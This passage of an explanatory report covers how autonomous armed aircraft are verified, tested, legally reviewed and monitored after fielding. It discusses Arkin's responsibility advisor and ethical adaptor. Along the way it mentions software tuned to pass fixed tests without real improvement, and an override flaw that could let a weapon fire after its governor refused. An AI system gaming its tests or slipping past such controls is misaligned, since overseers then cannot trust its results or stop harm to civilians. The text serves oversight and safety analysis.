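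This proof is about the agent's decisions, not their effects. Fisher, Dennis and Webster, in *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, give the general form of such a guarantee:

*if the agent believes that an action will eventually lead to something bad, it never intends that action.*

Suppose C runs low on fuel and must land. Its planner labels the road "people" and a hayfield "no people", so C lands in the hayfield and hits a child asleep in the hay. C's choice was correct given its beliefs, so the proof still holds. Fisher and colleagues accept this limit because nobody can model the real world precisely. They compare the agent to a competent person who makes the safest choice on the information available, and would call it "innocent" if its beliefs were simply wrong. Because the proof covers the agent's choice, an investigator can look for the fault in the map, the camera or the labels first.

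A proof also can't reveal a bad specification. The ranking records whether a plan risks a harm, but not how likely the harm is or how many people it would affect, so landing beside one farmer ranks the same as landing in a crowd. The researchers considered only civilian flights, wrote the alternative plans and their labels by hand, and left open whether the method works for larger systems. *Formal Raising* (2026) mentions later work by Ghosh and Smith that covers several agents and changing surroundings and uses an uncrewed aircraft as its example.

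Fisher and colleagues recommend different methods for different parts of a machine. Applied to B, their advice looks like this:

| Part | Example | Suitable method |
|---|---|---|
| High-level decisions | Locking the weapon when the link fails | Formal verification |
| Continuous control | Holding its height in gusty wind | Mathematical analysis and simulation |
| Hardware | The camera, the radio and the lock itself | Tests in real conditions |

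This division assumes that the decisions come from software with explicit goals and beliefs. A language model has neither in a form that a model checker can read. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) also considers complete formal verification unrealistic for whole complex systems. If B used a language model as its planner, engineers could still prove that the separate locking software never unlocks the weapon without a valid order, but they would have to test the rest of the system.

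### How many clean trials are enough

If an agent fails in a fraction *p* of trials, and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. After *n* clean trials, a tester can rule out, with 95% confidence, any failure rate that would have made such a clean run less than 5% likely. The limit is the value of *p* for which

*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.*

When *n* is large, this gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

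| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 21 | 13% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

A short campaign like the 21 flights of the AI-flown X-62A can prove little. Nobody disconnected the AI during the fights, but even if each flight counts as one trial, that record is compatible with a need to disconnect it on about one flight in eight. The engineers also kept changing the software, so the flights didn't all test the same system.

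One failure raises the limit to about 4.7/*n*, so a tester would need about 47,000 trials to support the same claim of 1 in 10,000. Engineers can fix the fault, but the trials before the fix tested different software.

Even a rate of one serious mistake per 10,000 encounters may be too high for a weapon. If an army's aircraft together encounter 1,000 groups of people a day, they would make such a mistake about once every ten days.

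To estimate how often the agent misses a surrender, the tester also has to count only the scenes that contain one. If one scene in a hundred does, 30,000 scenes without an error include only 300 surrenders, which is too few to rule out that the agent misses 1% of them. Replaying 300 recorded surrenders a hundred times each in slightly different light adds almost nothing if the agent's mistakes depend on how people hold their hands, which the replays don't change.

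### When test results stop applying

The 3/*n* rule assumes that the agent will meet the same mixture of situations in use as in testing. Suppose it fails in 1 of 10,000 familiar scenes and 2% of unfamiliar ones, and that 5% of scenes in the valley are unfamiliar, perhaps because of smoke. The overall failure rate is then about 11 in 10,000, with about nine tenths of the failures in unfamiliar scenes. More trials in clear air wouldn't reveal the problem. The software's confidence might not reveal it either, because calibration can also fail in unfamiliar conditions.

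An enemy makes the average failure rate even less useful. If an agent always fails in a situation that arises by chance once in 10,000 encounters, random testing will show a low failure rate, but an enemy who discovers the situation can create it every day. Testers therefore need an opposing team that is free to search for weaknesses, and should report what the team found and how long it took, as well as the average failure rate. The Senate committee's draft law would require tests against "adaptive adversaries", according to the Arms Control Association.

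If engineers retrain the aircraft's image software every month, no version will be in use long enough to complete 30,000 trials, which take 300 days at 100 trials a day. In *Winning by the Rules*, Wood and Hamilton (2026) point out that armies have good reasons to retrain such software on recent data from the war, but even small changes to the data can significantly alter what a model does.

Engineers can keep some of the old evidence by separating the system's parts. If B's lock runs on its own computer and nobody has changed the lock, its earlier tests still count. They can test the retrained image software by repeating a fixed set of scenes and adding new ones from the valley. They should keep some scenes secret from the developers, who might otherwise tune the software to pass the test without otherwise improving it.

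### Four stages of testing

Engineers can run 30,000 trials in a simulator, but those trials cover only the conditions they have imagined. Real trials are slower and more expensive, but engineers can use them to check whether the simulator was right. A sensible programme therefore moves from simulation to range trials, then to realistic exercises and limited fielding.

| Stage | What it adds | Result that should stop progress |
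|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Thousands of scenes, including wrong maps and lost messages | The weapon unlocks without a current order, even once |
| Range trials with the weapon disarmed | Real cameras, radios and weather | The lock fails, or the sensors do much worse than the simulator predicted |
| Realistic exercises | Soldiers, actors playing villagers, jamming and an opposing team | The opposing team can repeatedly cause a forbidden action, or the captain approves bad requests |
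| Limited fielding | Real villagers, dust, fatigue and an actual enemy | Someone comes to unlawful harm, near misses exceed the agreed limit, or records are missing |

A bad result at one stage can also invalidate the results of an earlier one. Suppose the simulator predicts that C's camera will miss 5% of raised hands, or about ten in 200 range trials. If the camera misses 30, the simulator's model of the camera is wrong, and engineers have to correct it and repeat every simulated trial that involved people.

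DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, supports range equipment that links live aircraft and ground systems with simulated weapons in real time. It has asked the armed services to invest in linking more kinds of equipment, including autonomous systems. Testers could then see whom B would have attacked, without endangering the actors. But actors know that nobody will shoot them, so they may surrender more clearly than frightened people do.

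During the first weeks of fielding, B should fly with its weapon disarmed and record each attack it would have proposed. Officers and lawyers can then compare these proposals with what the people on the ground turned out to be doing. The officers may never find out who some of those people were, and they should count each unresolved case as a possible mistake.

The testers should set all these limits before the trials begin, because afterwards a team with a deadline will be tempted to explain away each failure.

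### Legal approval of software that changes

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to review every new weapon before they use it to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. The United States isn't bound by the article but has reviewed its weapons as a matter of policy since 1974.

Wood and Hamilton separate three US processes that people often confuse. The legal review assesses whether forces could use the weapon lawfully. The senior review under Directive 3000.09 assesses whether an autonomous weapon meets the department's policy. Testing establishes what the weapon can and can't do, and both reviews depend on its results. For example, a lawyer can't judge from a description of B's purpose whether B would recognise a surrender.

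Unlike a rifle, B may change after its review. If its software keeps learning during missions, it will soon differ from the version the reviewers approved. Freezing the software before take-off prevents this for one flight, but engineers will still want to update it between flights. Reviewing every update would be the safest rule, although it could leave the aircraft using old software that confuses a new type of farm vehicle with an army truck. Reviewing only "major" updates is quicker, but a few hundred new training pictures may change B's behaviour more than a new radio does.

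The designer and the reviewers could agree in advance on which changes require a new legal review. Any change to the permitted targets, the safety constraints or the lock would require one. Retrained image software would first go through the fixed tests, and would need a new review if it did worse on any group of protected persons, even if its average had improved. Dennis and Fisher suggest that systems that adapt to their users could similarly recheck themselves against standard scenarios and report any conflict. For a weapon, someone other than the developer should run those checks.

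In 2026, Wood and Hamilton proposed that armed forces place legal and operational advisers inside defence companies to comment throughout development. They argue that a review at the end of development leaves the reviewers behind the technology, and that any fault they find forces engineers to redo every version built on top of it.

An adviser could, for example, notice in the first month that B has no way to record why it chose a target, while adding one is still cheap. But the proposal deliberately adds no oversight, and the companies would decide whether to ask for advice, so a company that doesn't want to hear about a problem could avoid asking. Advisers who have worked on a design for two years may also find it hard to reject. The arrangement would be safer if people other than the advisers made the final decision and could see all the advice the company had received.

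The Senate committee's draft would change the rules themselves, by writing the directive's senior review into law together with criteria for testing.

### US testing capacity

These reforms rely on an office that has lost much of its staff. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered DOT&E to shrink from 94 employees to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, according to The Washington Times (2025). He wrote that an internal review had found redundant and nonessential functions that didn't help the department deploy the best systems quickly. He also ended the office's contractor support unless its leaders asked for an exception.

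The office then reduced the number of programmes it planned to oversee from 251 to 152, according to POGO, a watchdog group that criticised the cuts. By these figures, each employee's share still rose from about 2.7 programmes to 3.3. The actual increase is probably larger, because the figures leave out the contractors.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the effects of the reorganisation in June 2026. Its *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) acknowledges that the reorganisation streamlined some processes, but reports that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) quotes a warning that troops could receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls". The article says nearly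 100 civilian posts were cut, which is hard to reconcile with The Washington Times's count of 82 civilians before the cuts.

Outsiders will also find it harder to see what the office does, because the Pentagon is ending its public reports on weapons testing, as Terrill (2026) reported on 31 August in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*. The Pentagon says the cuts to the office will save money, while critics expect costly mistakes. The armed services still run their own tests, so an aircraft like B could still be tested, but the cuts mean that fewer independent people will check the results as weapons become harder to test.

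### After the aircraft enter service

Problems the tests miss will show up in use, but finding them requires a record of each important decision. B's record should include the pictures it used, its confidence in each identification, the orders and map it carried, its software version, the messages it received, and each time a monitor stepped in. B has to store all this on board while the link is down, preferably in a form that survives a crash, and send a copy to A in case nobody recovers the wreck.

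The record also has to name the responsible people. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) explains that current technical protocols can establish that an agent had permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether that person had the authority to grant the permission. A log entry of "authorised" is therefore not enough, and the entry should identify the captain, the order and when the order expired.

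Commanders can use near misses to detect a problem before anyone gets hurt. For B, a near miss could be an attack that the captain refused, or an identification that changed on the second look. Suppose B normally causes a serious mistake in 1 of 10,000 encounters and a near miss in 1 of 100. In the next 1,000 encounters, its commanders should expect about ten near misses and probably no serious mistakes. If they see 20 near misses, they can ground the aircraft and look for the cause, because chance alone would produce that many in fewer than 1 in 200 such periods.

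Software should report these events automatically, because people under pressure forget to, and some will hold back because they worry about their careers. Operators still need an easy way to add what no sensor recorded, such as a villager's complaint that an aircraft had chased a car.

The incident repository in the Senate committee's draft would let units combine their experience. A squadron may dismiss a strange identification as bad luck until it sees that four others using the same software had the same problem. This works only if the entries describe events in the same way and record how many encounters each unit had. Otherwise, a unit that flies more or reports more honestly will look more dangerous.

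Somebody must also have the power to act on the reports. The captain should be able to ground all three aircraft at once, without having to prove they are faulty. A serious failure in one aircraft should suspend every other aircraft with the same software, including those in other units. A suspension order can't reach aircraft that have lost their link, so B's authority to use its weapon should expire after each flight and need renewing before the next.

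Suspension can end once investigators have found the cause and the corrected aircraft has repeated the relevant tests. If they can't find the cause, or no update can fix it because C's camera is too weak, the army should withdraw the aircraft from that kind of mission.

### Arkin's responsibility advisor

Ronald Arkin's group designed two components to go with the ethical governor, one for use before a mission and the other after something goes wrong. *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, by Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, describes the responsibility advisor, a program that requires a person to accept responsibility for a mission before the robot can start it.

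The advisor works in five steps:

1. It checks that the operator has permission to run the mission, and when the operator last had training.
2. The operator selects a mission that a commander has approved.
3. The advisor explains each of the robot's obligations to use force, one at a time, with related cases from the news. The operator has to accept every one.
4. It does the same for any prohibitions that have changed since the operator's training.
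5. The operator types their name to accept responsibility.

In a trial, one of the researchers played an inexperienced user. In the cemetery scenario, based on a real gathering of Taliban fighters, the advisor correctly presented both the obligation to attack and the prohibition that overrode it. In another scenario, based on a video in which a helicopter pilot is told to kill a wounded man, it presented the relevant rules on prisoners and the wounded. The trial showed that the partly complete prototype displayed the right rules. A tired captain could still click through ten screens without reading them, and the trial didn't show that operators would understand the rules or behave better. The researchers planned to study that next.

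The advisor also handles overrides during the mission, and its published logic has a flaw. An override reverses whatever the governor has decided. Suppose the governor permits an attack and the captain overrides it. A child then walks into view, and the governor changes its decision to "do not fire". If the override is still on, it reverses that decision too, and the weapon can fire. Turning a refusal into permission is supposed to take two people, but here it happens without anyone requesting it. The remedy is a separate stop signal that always takes priority. Formal verification is good at finding faults like this because there are so few combinations to check.

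The advisor can't detect harm by itself, because it does its main work before take-off. It is designed to show operators how ethicists judged similar past missions, so it could pass on a warning from an earlier flight, but only if someone had discovered the harm, investigated it and added the case to the library.

### Arkin's ethical adaptor

The ethical adaptor restricts a robot's weapons after the robot does more harm than it predicted. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2016) call the adaptor's score "guilt" in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, although they stress that the robot feels nothing. After each attack, the robot compares the harm it predicted with the harm it can find. If the harm it finds is greater, the adaptor adds points to the score. Operators can also add points by criticising the robot.

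As the total rises, the adaptor switches off the most destructive weapons first. It switches off all of them when the total reaches a maximum that people set in advance. The total can't fall during the mission. The weapons stay off until a review afterwards, unless an operator overrides the adaptor. The robot can continue with unarmed work, such as scouting.

In the demonstration, a simulated aircraft predicted that an attack would harm no civilians and cause no excessive damage. The attack killed two civilians and badly damaged a building. The adaptor calculated:

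*0.75 × (2 × 1 + 1 × 50 + 1 × 25) = 57.75.*

The two deaths counted for 1 point each. Exceeding the civilian deaths that the target's importance allowed added 50 points, and exceeding the allowed damage added 25. The points were then multiplied by 0.75 because the mission was of medium importance. A mission of high importance would have halved them. On a scale with a maximum of 100, the total was high enough that the aircraft lost its most destructive weapons. It lost the rest after more civilian deaths in a second attack.

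The researchers chose these numbers arbitrarily, but they show how much the settings matter. Any death among friendly forces would have raised the total to the maximum. If civilian deaths stayed within the number allowed for the target, each would have added only 0.75 points, so switching off every weapon would have taken 134 such deaths. If the robot had correctly predicted the deaths, its self-assessment would have added nothing, so the adaptor mainly penalizes bad predictions. A separate rule would have to cover harm that was foreseen but unacceptable.

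The adaptor also depends on someone finding the victims. In the demonstration, the aircraft detected the damaged building, but soldiers on the ground found the two deaths. Without their report, the total would have been 0.75 × 25, or about 19 points instead of 58.

No such report could reach B in the valley. Its own camera can't see people inside a collapsed house, or those who die later in hospital. If B had mistaken two farmers for fighters and killed them, it might repeat the mistake when it looked at their bodies, and count two dead fighters and no civilians. The adaptor also examines only attacks, so it would miss a driver who crashed while fleeing from C.

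To notice harm reliably, the adaptor would need evidence from outside the aircraft that fired, such as A's pictures, reports from the soldiers, hospital records and a way for villagers to report injuries. Most of this arrives hours or days later. Until it does, B shouldn't treat the absence of a report as evidence that nobody was hurt. It is safer to lock the weapon after any use of force until a person has examined the result. This could leave the convoy without armed support during a second attack, so the captain and senior commanders have to accept that risk beforehand.

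Arkin and colleagues argue that a robot that can stop using its weapons after an unexpected result is better than one that can't. That is fair, since a robot that misjudges the harm will either stay as dangerous as it was or become less dangerous. In their design, the robot would also learn new prohibitions from the review after the mission, but they hadn't built that step.

### A checklist for the convoy

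A reviewer could ask the following questions of whoever wants to send the three aircraft into the valley. If there is even one reason to reject the plan, the aircraft should stay on the ground, or at least B and C should stay disarmed.

| Question | Evidence to ask for | Reason to reject |
|---|---|---|
| Is this the version that passed the tests? | A list of the software, maps and orders on each aircraft | Something has changed and nobody has repeated the relevant tests |
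| Does the weapon stay locked without the captain? | A proof of the locking logic, and trials with a link that drops and returns | It has unlocked without a current order |
| What happens when the aircraft's beliefs are false? | Trials with a clinic missing from the map and people where none should be | The aircraft treat missing information as a sign of safety |
| Whom do the cameras fail to recognise? | Separate error rates for children, wounded people and surrenders, with the number of independent examples | The maker has only an overall accuracy figure |
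| Are the aircraft safe as a group? | Trials of all three together, with lost and delayed messages | The maker has tested them only one at a time |
| Can the captain catch a mistake? | Exercises in which some requests to use force are wrong | The captain approves most of the wrong requests |
| What did the opposing team find? | Its full report, including failures that engineers say they have fixed | It can still cause a forbidden action |
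| Does the legal approval fit this mission? | A weapons review covering this version and its use near civilians | The lawyers assumed an empty battlefield |
| Could an investigator reconstruct a bad decision? | The records from a trial in which one aircraft crashes | Nobody can tell what the aircraft saw or who authorised the action |
| How would anyone learn that a villager had been hurt? | A plan that uses sources other than the aircraft that caused the harm | The plan relies on B's own camera |
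| Who can stop the flights, and how quickly? | The name of that person, and a drill that grounds every aircraft with the same software | An aircraft without a link keeps its permission to fire |
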